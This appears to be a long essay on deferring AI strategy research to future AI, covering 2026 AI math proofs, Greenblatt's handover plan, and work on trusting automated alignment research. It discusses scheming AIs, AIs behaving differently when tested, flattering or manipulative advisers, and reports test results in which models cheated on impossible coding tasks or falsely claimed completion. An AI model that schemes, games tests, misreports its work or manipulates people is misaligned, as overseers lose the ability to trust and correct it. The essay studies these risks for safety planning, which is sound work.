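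Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI or its agents might have benefited from work that he and Alpöge had done using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work, but at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said it was impossible for Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but that its Euler proof works by totally different means.

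The dispute matters less for the value of early research than for credit. On either account, the Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on ideas two people had published years earlier. The dispute is over whether it also drew on work from August 2026. Even the rumour helped OpenAI, because it suggested that such problems were within reach.

Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, but the proof might have come only months later without them. OpenAI's agents handled the unforced Euler equations by a different route. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released another AI-assisted proof, this time of a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says it follows one of the expected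 paths, which is to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one exists nearby. Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had used computers in a broadly similar way in 2013, for a fluid in a cylinder. So AI research drew on human groundwork, but it had more than one line of groundwork to choose from. Groundwork as a whole can make AI labour more productive even if any single piece of it is fairly easy to replace.

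People kept their lead for less time on the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Tom Wolff made an important advance on the three-dimensional case in 1995. Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) describes how Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl built on it to finish that case 30 years later. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a statement about how sharply waves can focus, in every dimension, which also settled Kakeya in every dimension. *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, notes that Wang and Zahl's theorem had become a special case of an AI result in about a year and a half.

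The most lasting human contributions here were the questions. Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991, and mathematicians already knew that it would imply several other conjectures, so they could see immediately how important the proof was. The proof depends on a new auxiliary equation. The three-dimensional theorem may have contributed techniques or confidence, but the theorem itself was superseded almost at once.

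The Navier–Stokes and local smoothing proofs are evidence against the view that AI can only get easy results. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model in which a person and a robot each pick four apples, but the robot can reach only the low ones. It estimated that, as of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional labour, and that running an agent twice would not produce two weeks' worth. It concluded from this that AI lacked the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. Within eight months AI had produced several such ideas. None of them required AI to invent a new subject, though, so Vaintrob and colleagues' point about concepts could still be right.

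Mathematics also has an example of groundwork that failed. For almost 30 years, computer scientists believed the exponential time hypothesis, which, roughly, limits how quickly any algorithm can solve a standard logic problem. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, reports that hundreds of papers had relied on it to show that other problems were hard. In October, OpenAI's models proved it false. The arguments in those papers are still valid, but they no longer show that the problems are hard. Relying on the hypothesis wasn't careless, since almost all the experts believed it. The field discovered the mistake because the hypothesis was precise enough to disprove.

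These cases suggest that AI research made the next step in a known line of research much less valuable, but precise questions, unusual methods and large theories remained useful. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is an extreme example. Tao says that, from a first look, it seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a vast theory that people have built since the 1960s to connect number theory with other parts of mathematics. A researcher who hopes to help later AI should probably prefer a new method or a better question to one more result of a familiar kind.

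But these examples are all successes, and they come from a subject that people had prepared unusually well. Nobody knows how AI would have done in a field that had no agreed problems and only a few dozen full-time researchers.

### Strategy has no proof checker

Strategy research is much closer to that description, and it has nothing like Lean. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods, and he contrasts this with conceptual research. Most disputed strategy questions are conceptual.

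In mathematics, bad guidance does little harm when a checker can test the results. OpenAI assigned some groups of agents to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. It didn't need to know which groups were right, because Lean would reject a false claim. If ten groups of AI systems produce ten plans for preventing a coup, no similar test exists, so somebody has to choose among them.

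This makes human understanding more of a complement to AI labour in strategy than in mathematics. Suppose an adviser needs 20 hours to assess a plan properly and has 2,000 hours a year. She can assess 100 plans, whether AI systems write 1,000 or a million. If earlier research gives her a framework that halves the time, she can assess 200. The framework remains just as useful if AI labour grows a thousandfold, at least until AI systems can do the assessment and she has good reason to trust them with it.

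The lack of a checker also makes mistakes more harmful. If strategy researchers relied on a shared belief, as complexity theorists rely on the exponential time hypothesis, and that belief was wrong, AI systems might write thousands of reports based on it and nobody would find out in time. So an early framework can help or harm later research more in strategy than in mathematics, depending on whether it is sound.

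People also need to understand a strategy more fully than a proof before they can rely on it. The Riemann proof is enormous and exists only as computer code, but mathematicians can rely on the theorem while they work out how the proof goes. A parliament can't adopt a constitution for the age of AI without understanding it, because its members have to explain it, amend it and apply it to cases that the drafters didn't foresee. Tao worries about understanding even in mathematics. Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

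One of Nesov's readers concluded that if AI assistance is close, the most important things to produce now are a way to verify an approach, so that people can hand it off, and evidence about whether the approach will eventually work. For the division of star systems, that might mean a short list of requirements that any scheme has to meet, with some hard cases to test it on. A researcher could write that in a few months, and it would still be useful if AI later proposed a scheme that nobody had thought of.

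## The case for preparing the handover, and doubts about trusting the answers

A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* asked, roughly, why people should do any strategy research now if AI systems are going to do most of it. The commenter wrote that so much of the authors' hope rested on later AI that it wasn't clear Forethought should do strategy at all, rather than trying very hard to make sure that AI does it well.

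The same commenter gave one reason to keep doing some strategy research now, even on questions that can wait. People who have worked on a question know what good work on it looks like and have a better idea of how to automate it, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do. The choice between doing the research and preparing to hand it over may also matter less than it seems, because doing a lot of strategy research might be one of the best ways to produce training data for AI strategists, though the commenter doubted that the two aims fully overlap.

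### Learning the job before hiring for it

Having worked on a question helps people choose among AI-written reports about it. Suppose only one in ten reports is sound. An official who can't tell the difference accepts half of the sound reports and half of the others, so 10% of what she accepts is sound. A colleague who has worked on the question accepts 80% of the sound reports and 10% of the others, which raises the share to 47%. Having ten times as many reports would not change either share.

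Acquiring this kind of judgement should take much less work than answering the question. Someone who has spent three months trying and failing to work out how to share out star systems may already know most of the ways such a scheme can go wrong. So the hiring argument supports doing a little work on many questions, but it gives little reason to spend a whole career on one that can wait.

The analogy with hiring also makes AI's strategic work look easier to judge than it is. An employer usually finds out within a year whether a new employee is any good, but a plan for dividing galaxies may not show its faults for centuries. Unlike job applicants, AI systems are also trained on human ratings, so they may become very good at winning approval without becoming equally good at strategy.

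### What people can prepare

One way to prepare for the handover is to collect data. Carlsmith expects a shortage of data to be a serious practical obstacle to automating alignment research, because the field is young and has few good examples to learn from and few experts to give feedback. Strategy research has the same problem and even fewer people. Some of the most useful data may come from other fields, such as records of careful people working through hard questions, or of international negotiations, where AI strategy researchers have no special skill.

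People also need material for testing AIs. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), suggests using unpublished research. He mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both have some. An AI can't have memorised a finding that nobody released, so testers could see whether it reaches the same finding or a better one. Anything that strategy researchers publish as training data can no longer be used this way, which is a reason to hold some of it back.

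Forecasting questions are easier to produce in bulk. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents search the web, write questions about future events, and look up the answers. It produced 1,499 varied questions and resolved them several months later. Earlier automated efforts relied on recurring data such as the weather and share prices. But many strategy questions don't resolve within months. A question like "will AI weaken parliaments?" also needs a date and a definition before anyone can score an answer, and the scorable version may miss what the person wanted to know.

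Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describe three tools for what it calls strategic awareness. The first would make asking about the future as easy as using a search engine. Asked how good British AI will be in two years, it would turn the question into several precise ones, look up how often similar things have happened, search for other evidence, and return probabilities with an explanation. Forethought judged in February 2026 that existing systems were comparable to strong human forecasters. However, the systems' confidence did not reliably match their accuracy, and past frequencies are least helpful for some of the most important questions.

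The second tool would run scenarios. A user would describe a situation and a proposed action, AI systems would play the governments and companies involved, and another AI would act as game master and decide what happens next. The tool would repeat this hundreds of times and report the turning points. Any bias in the game master would affect every run, so 500 runs that end the same way may be no better evidence than one. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, but Forethought suggests trying the method on past events, using AI systems trained only on text from before those events.

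The third tool would search public records and news to work out what organisations are really doing and why. It could easily produce plausible theories with too much confidence. All three tools could also help people who are plotting something. Forethought thinks the tools would do more good than harm, but calls this a judgement call.

Governments and large organisations are the most likely early users, so some of the preparation has to happen inside them. Even if a forecasting tool would benefit a ministry as a whole, some official has to want it enough to risk her reputation on it, and her colleagues have to learn where it does well and badly. They could learn this by using it for a year or two on questions that resolve quickly. A track record takes time to build however fast the AI is, which is a good reason to begin before the important decisions have to be made.

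Leaving strategy research to later AI would not work if the AI told people what they wanted to hear. Carlsmith imagines asking an AI for a plan and getting one that appeals to your biases about the subject. Suppose a ministry's staff rate their AI adviser's reports, and all think a coup is impossible. They will give low marks to warnings of one, and training on those marks will teach the system to leave the warnings out, however much it knows about coups. An easy test is to give the adviser the same evidence for users with opposite opinions and see whether its advice changes.

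AI companies may have reasons to want an adviser that doesn't criticize them. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a good understanding of the situation might tell a company's staff that the company has been reckless. The company could train the AI not to say so, or avoid building AI with such good judgement. The alternative is an AI that is politically shrewd about what it says, which he also finds somewhat scary.

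He expects ordinary commercial pressure to solve a reasonable share of the problem. Customers want AI that follows instructions on short tasks whose results they can check, so companies will probably achieve that without outside help. Companies face much less pressure to build AI with good judgement on questions where nobody soon finds out who was right. People outside the companies should therefore put most of their effort into improving that judgement.

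### Why a few months could matter

Greenblatt imagines many thousands of AI copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that rate, each copy would do about four years of human thinking in one month, and more than twelve years in three. If AI becomes good at strategy three months before a dangerous decision instead of on the same day, people could have a decade's worth of thinking about it.

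A tool that speeds up all AI progress equally doesn't make the advice arrive any earlier relative to the danger, and neither does a general slowdown. Greenblatt therefore wants to bring forward the specific abilities that safety and strategy work need, such as research on messy conceptual questions and decision-making under deep uncertainty. Some of the training for these could use tasks that are easy to score, including forecasting and games whose rules the players don't know for certain.

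### What Greenblatt would hand over

Greenblatt's plan goes well beyond asking AI for advice, to a full handover in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their more capable successors and keeping them aligned. The AIs also make the strategic decisions and deal with outside dangers, such as less careful AI projects, foreign adversaries and terrorists. By then, people could no longer reliably stop the AIs if they turned out to be seriously misaligned.

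Even under a full handover, people would settle the long-run questions about values, including how to govern Earth and what to do with the stars. The AIs would get humanity safely to the point where people could decide them, and would keep the options open until then. This requires the AIs to be corrigible, meaning that they obey some group of people, are honest with it, and don't manipulate it or resist when it wants to change their instructions.

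He would much prefer more time, but if nobody can get it, he thinks a rushed handover is probably the best option left. The handover could also happen in stages. If a company's AIs were trustworthy at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later generation of AIs could take over, although the company would lose part of its lead because people work more slowly.

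Greenblatt would hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, and probably no more capable than top human experts. More capable AIs are more likely to scheme, or secretly pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate. They are also harder to oversee and do more damage if somebody steals or misuses them.

He doesn't think speed is a good reason to wait for smarter AI, since expert-level AIs might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. Suppose people need three months to make the handover safe, and the AIs then need to do thinking that would take people two years. That thinking takes about five weeks at 20 times human speed, and a day and a half at 500 times. The faster AI saves about one month out of four, but adds risk at the most dangerous moment. Expert-level AIs can also decide later, after much more thought, whether to build something smarter.

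The plan may not work if good strategy requires learning from scarce information as efficiently as the best human experts do. An AI that could do that would also have far more data than any person, so it might be vastly superhuman in many areas before anyone could trust it with strategy. Greenblatt guesses that strategy work doesn't require such efficiency, but he isn't confident. He also worries that companies will keep putting off the planning, because handing decisions to AI sounds scarier than training a more powerful model.

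### The basin and its price

The first AIs don't have to be perfect if they are good enough to improve their successors. Greenblatt calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". AIs in the basin are aligned, wise and competent enough to avoid disasters and to make each generation better than the last in all three respects. He is fairly confident that something like this exists, but says it is unclear how it would work or how hard it is to get in.

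A toy model shows how a basin could arise. Let f be the share of important judgements that one generation of AIs gets wrong. A mistake passes to the next generation only if the AIs doing the design work make it and the AIs checking the work miss it. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is f². Suppose also that each generation's problems are hard enough to double the result:

f(next) = 2f²

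If the first AIs get less than 50% of their judgements wrong, each generation makes fewer errors than the last, and if they get more than 50% wrong, each generation makes more. AIs that start at 40% produce successors that get 32% wrong, and the following generations get 20%, 8% and 1% wrong. AIs that start at 60% produce successors that get 72% wrong, and the generation after that gets everything wrong.

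This result depends heavily on the checkers and the designers making different mistakes. If they have the same blind spots, every mistake gets through and the rule becomes f(next) = 2f. There is then no basin, and AIs that start with 1% of their judgements wrong have successors with 64% wrong six generations later.

Staying in the basin takes research effort that a company could otherwise spend on making its AI more capable. Greenblatt says the extra effort could be negligible or ten times the effort spent on capabilities. With a fixed number of computers, extra effort takes extra time. If a reckless competitor needs two months to reach some level of capability, a careful company that puts in 50% more effort needs three, so it must start with a one-month lead. If the extra effort is ten times the original, it needs a 20-month lead. The AIs might reduce the lead required by gaining time, for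 example by helping governments coordinate or by giving competitors better safety methods.

Greenblatt puts the AIs' chance of managing the risks at ">90%?" if they have a good start and a small or moderate lead, such as one month. The question mark is his, and he gives no calculation. If the chance of a good start is only 50%, the overall chance of success by this route falls to about 45%, plus whatever luck adds. He admits that nobody knows how good the start has to be. His rough target is AI whose judgement and alignment match those of a group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers.

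Above all, Greenblatt assumes for most of the discussion that somebody has already made sure the AIs aren't scheming. He also sets aside attackers who poison the training data or hijack the AIs, and AIs that behave differently because they can tell they are being tested. These are large assumptions. He thinks that for a careful developer with months of lead, most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. On companies' default path, he thinks somewhat more of it comes from AIs that lack the wisdom, alignment or skill for the job.

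Testing the AIs would be hard even if they weren't scheming. They work so fast that a trial a fifth as long as the real run could still cover several years' worth of human work, and people might then need years to check the results. Greenblatt expects "a huge mess" if people have only a few months for all of this.

A common objection is that safety researchers disagree so much that good judgement on these questions must be very rare. He replies that judgement as good as that of several well-known researchers would probably be enough, even though they disagree enormously with one another. Worse judgement might make the work five times slower, but he doesn't think it would usually be fatal.

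### Mistakes that nobody intends

A fivefold delay is tolerable only if somebody eventually notices the mistakes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that people may not notice the mistakes, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

In one plan, each generation of AIs helps to show that the next one is safe. The result is an estimate of the chance that the next generation isn't scheming. This estimate depends on hard-to-check questions, where there is no clear test of a right answer and human judgement is unreliable. For example, researchers have to decide what an honesty test in a laboratory implies about an AI with real power. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

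Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new AI is scheming, and then receive ten papers, each of which would halve the odds of scheming if its methods were sound. If the papers were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, and the papers show nothing if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or 50 times as high. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly lower that figure, so a good test of the theory would be much more useful.

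Strategy reports could fail in the same way. Ten AI reports might conclude that a country is safe from a coup because all ten assume that soldiers would refuse illegal orders. Someone who read only the conclusions would mistake them for ten independent confirmations.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will be worse with AI. Copies of one model share the same training. They can also produce far more research than people have time to review, and people may be unable to follow some of their arguments. Reviewers won't think to look for some of their other mistakes. For instance, an AI might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would alert the model being tested.

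Training on human approval makes this harder to correct. If a system makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers catch 90, training gradually removes those 90 and leaves the 10 that nobody catches. The reviewers now see almost no mistakes and trust the system more. The system has improved, but the reviewers can no longer learn anything about its remaining faults by reading its work.

Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests as evidence that such errors already happen. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible task in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. The testers caught these errors, so the figures are weak evidence of how many errors people miss.

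Science has often recovered from shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that a substance called the aether carried light waves, but physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues note that correction works less well in fields like psychology, where firm tests are harder to find. In alignment, researchers may correct a shared mistake only after a company has released a dangerous AI. Many strategic decisions are easier to correct. A government can amend a bad reporting rule a year later, but it may not be able to undo a coup, so the argument applies most strongly to irreversible decisions.

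Greenblatt agrees that these tasks are hard to check and that it will be difficult to test AIs on them. His estimate of over 90% applies only to AIs that have had a good start. Bowkis and colleagues explain how people could wrongly believe they had achieved a good start, a case his estimate doesn't cover.

### Starting with research that people can test

Carlsmith had already proposed a way round this in 2025. People would first automate the alignment research that they can test by experiment, and then use that research to find out how far to trust AI on the rest. The first stage needs only AIs about as good at the work as top human experts, not a superintelligence.

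Carlsmith separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Most people can't check a string theory textbook line by line, but they may trust it because they know its authors were competent and trying to get it right. It is harder to know this about an AI. Automated experiments could help with both kinds of judgement. Automated researchers could test thousands of ways to help people evaluate work, such as splitting a problem into parts or having two AIs argue opposite sides. They could also study how AIs behave when they move from tasks that people can check to ones that people can't, and look inside the models for signs of dishonest reasoning.

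Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments. In one, non-experts would try to judge questions that experts can answer, and researchers would see which kinds of AI help bring their judgments closest to the experts'. In another, AI systems would continue research projects that people finished after the AIs' training data ends, so researchers could compare the AIs' work with the real outcome.

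But somebody still has to decide whether a method that works on a chemistry question will work on a question about coups. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training an AI on a checkable substitute is only as good as the substitute. For example, an AI that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests may learn the flaws in those tests. Splitting a problem into parts has a similar weakness, because some parts still need judgement, and someone has to combine the answers without counting the same evidence twice.

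Carlsmith concedes that these experiments are harder in fields like philosophy and futurism, where reliable answers are scarce. Most strategy questions are conceptual too, so they would be among the last that his plan covers. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first automated alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances. Even if he is right, people could have excellent AI help with experiments well before they have good reason to trust AI on strategy.

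Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can directly measure how well good behaviour carries over to tasks that people can't judge. Greenblatt suggests that developers estimate it by deliberately training some AIs with weaker checking than they could manage, or only on short tasks. They would then use their best checks to see how these AIs behave on longer and harder tasks. If weaker checking makes the AIs' behaviour much worse, their behaviour will probably get worse again on tasks that nobody can check. If it makes little difference, people have some reason to trust the AIs further. Greenblatt doesn't expect the measurements to be so clean in practice.

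Until somebody has such measurements, an AI adviser that does well on exercises resembling its training may do much worse in the first unfamiliar crisis. People who prepare tests for AI strategists should make some of the tests very different from anything the developers have trained on, which is another use for unpublished work.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Better tests help only if there is a right answer to test for. Some strategy questions depend on decision theory, where there may be no right answer.

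In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But by the time you choose, the money is either there or not, so taking both boxes always gives you $1,000 more than taking one. People who favor one box and people who favor both can agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about what to do, so no experiment would settle the matter.

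A dispute like this could matter in practice if AI systems negotiate for rival governments. Each system might gain by being the first to commit irrevocably to refusing less than 80% of whatever they are dividing, provided the other side sees this and gives in. If both commit, there is no deal. An AI could be very good at most things and still handle this badly. Two AIs could also reason flawlessly by their own standards and end up in a disaster that neither government wanted.

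Ethics raises the same difficulty. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith describes much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments, for example, but people still care a great deal about how we extend them. Carlsmith, who works on Claude's values at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, expects sufficiently advanced AIs to know how people would reason about such questions. He is less sure that they will reason that way themselves.

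Carlsmith thinks some of these problems, such as policy on space settlement, may wait until AI can help make later AIs better philosophers. He is more worried about manipulation, because it becomes a problem as soon as people rely on very capable AI advisers. Suppose an AI can predict that a minister will choose one policy if it explains the options one way, and the opposite policy if it explains them another way. Asking her which explanation she prefers wouldn't solve the problem, since the wording of that question may also determine her answer. So it is worth working out now what counts as manipulation by an AI adviser, even though most of moral philosophy can wait.

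Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful, giving about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AIs fell short, the writer thinks they would probably get closer than people do. One proposal relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would train AIs slightly better than themselves, those AIs would judge the next generation, and so on. In another proposal, from Carl Shulman, developers would build several AIs with different rules of reasoning, see which rules do best on questions with known answers, and then ask the AIs that use those rules the questions people can't answer.

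Bentham's Bulldog admits that both methods could fail. The best possible follower of Kant may be no better or worse a philosopher than the best possible utilitarian, so the first method could lead to either view. And the rules that work best in physics may not work best in ethics, where reaching the right answer could depend on starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog would put most trust in answers that several methods agree on. But agreement is weak evidence if all the AIs learned from the same books, just as it is among ten papers based on one theory.

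A critic in the comments on Carlsmith's essay objects that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. Developers would then have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or build AI that somehow reproduces the whole range of human views, and the critic finds neither acceptable. Greenblatt suggests using a weighted combination of different human ways of reasoning, though somebody would still have to choose the weights.

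A modest precaution is to tell AI systems to be careful when they face such problems, and to ask people before making any irreversible commitment. This works only if the people understand the question. If an AI asks a minister in 2030 whether it may permanently bind her government to a bargaining position, she needs to know why that could be a mistake. Somebody has to explain this to her before then, so that she doesn't have to rely entirely on the AI that is asking.

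## Whether AI help with strategy will arrive in time, and for whom

Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar define the early period as ending shortly after humanity can do 100 times as much strategy research as it does today. 80,000 Hours guesses that "dozens" of people now do dedicated work of this kind. If the number is about 50, a hundredfold increase would be equivalent to 5,000 people. AI can supply that only if there is enough AI labour, it is good at strategy, and the people who need it can use it. Even if all these conditions are met, the extra research may not lead to better decisions.

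### How fast AI research labour is growing

MacAskill and Moorhouse got the figure of 25-fold growth a year in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by multiplying a tenfold yearly fall in the price of running AI models by a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the computing power available to run them. The price estimate starts from GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in late 2022. By early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in less than three years, which they round to tenfold a year.

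The figure measures yearly growth in how many copies of a model companies could run if its ability stayed the same. It leaves out improvements in ability, which could make the true growth much faster. Anthropic informally estimated that better methods applied after a model's initial training were worth another factor of three a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that AI research labour is growing at least 600 times as fast as human research, based on growth of 2,400% a year compared with 4%. Doubling times give a smaller ratio of about 80, since AI labour would double every two and a half months and human research every 18 years. Either way, the human total hardly matters after a few years.

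They give slower and faster scenarios too, and it is easy to work out how long a hundredfold rise takes in each.

| Scenario | Growth a year | Time for a hundredfold rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs stop growing, and AI does not speed up its own development | 5-fold | 34 months |
| Training runs keep growing, but AI does not speed up its own development | 12-fold | 22 months |
| The trends of early 2025 continue | 25-fold | 17 months |
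| AI speeds up the development of AI software | 50-fold | 14 months |

The 5-fold rate is for the decade after AI research labour matches the human total. The slowest case takes only 20 months longer than the fastest. The date when AI systems start doing useful strategy work therefore matters more than how fast their numbers grow afterwards, and that date can't be predicted from price trends.

Strategy also needs very little of the total AI research labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are roughly ten million working human researchers. Once AI research labour matches that, 5,000 researcher-equivalents working on strategy would be 0.05% of it. They also imagine an earlier stage with 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts, where the same 5,000 would be 5%. A company in a race might refuse to give up 5%, but it would hardly notice losing 0.05%.

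Newer evidence suggests that some underlying trends have sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

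The steeper line covers only nine months at one company. A forum user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up. In the user's account, a model from around March 2026 combined two years of ordinary human research, and OpenAI then began using its unused computing power. The user calls this the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true. If it is right, much of the acceleration will not last.

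Loss also misses some kinds of progress. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. And a model that predicts OpenAI's code better may be no better at judging how likely a coup is. Pachocki published the figures partly so that companies could agree on limits and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. If they do that, both AI help with strategy and many of the dangers will come later.

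### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured more directly how much Anthropic's models are speeding up the company's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, according to an internal index of capabilities, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times.

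Doubling the speed of progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

- Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as from better software. If only the software work speeds up, it has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She uses 2 to 3 because the measurements are uncertain.
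- Better software takes experiments as well as researchers. If computing power for experiments and research labour are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9.
- Good ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. She ends up with about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to this result. But the result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. Cotra's 2.5 to 3 implies that software normally accounts for half to two-thirds of progress. Under the same assumptions, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires a little over twice the labour, while a speed-up of 3 requires 16 to 25 times as much, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

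Cotra stresses that a tenfold speed-up is worth more than having ten times the staff. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. If strategy researchers had the same advantage, they would be halfway to a hundredfold rise on a logarithmic scale. However, they usually can't run an experiment to find out whether an idea works, as Anthropic's researchers can, so the factor of ten may not apply to them.

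Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version. Hardly anyone outside has seen it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that people deciding what to postpone have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

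### Forecasts that were too slow

People who expected plenty of time have mostly been wrong so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd says anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

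| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
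| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Forecasters made their biggest errors in predicting how AI would perform on tests with known answers. Their forecasts of how much people would use AI or pay for it were closer, and most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Strategy research is probably more like AI use and its economic effects than like those tests, because its value depends on people using the results.

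Some forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred, the best-known being *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR described a simpler model, in one of the group's *Notes*, in which AI does 99% of AI research in about 2032.

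Vaintrob and colleagues made their own guess of five years in the same month, before OpenAI's loss began to fall faster and before METR studied Anthropic. Given the new evidence, early 2031 looks like a late estimate for when AI research labour will be abundant. The same evidence is a much weaker guide to when that labour will be good at strategy. If AI becomes good at strategy later than at other research, fewer questions will be safe to postpone.

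### Tasks that need judgement

AI systems are quickly getting better at work with a clear result. METR gives them tasks that people have also done and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

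METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

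Both tasks resemble strategy research more than coding does. Designing a test requires deciding what is worth finding out, and strategy researchers spend much of their time judging arguments that no experiment can settle. But the models' test designs have improved from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" with newer models such as Opus 5.5.

If AI's designs improve from borderline to good within another year, AI could be doing useful work of this kind by the end of 2027. But "borderline" isn't a number, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

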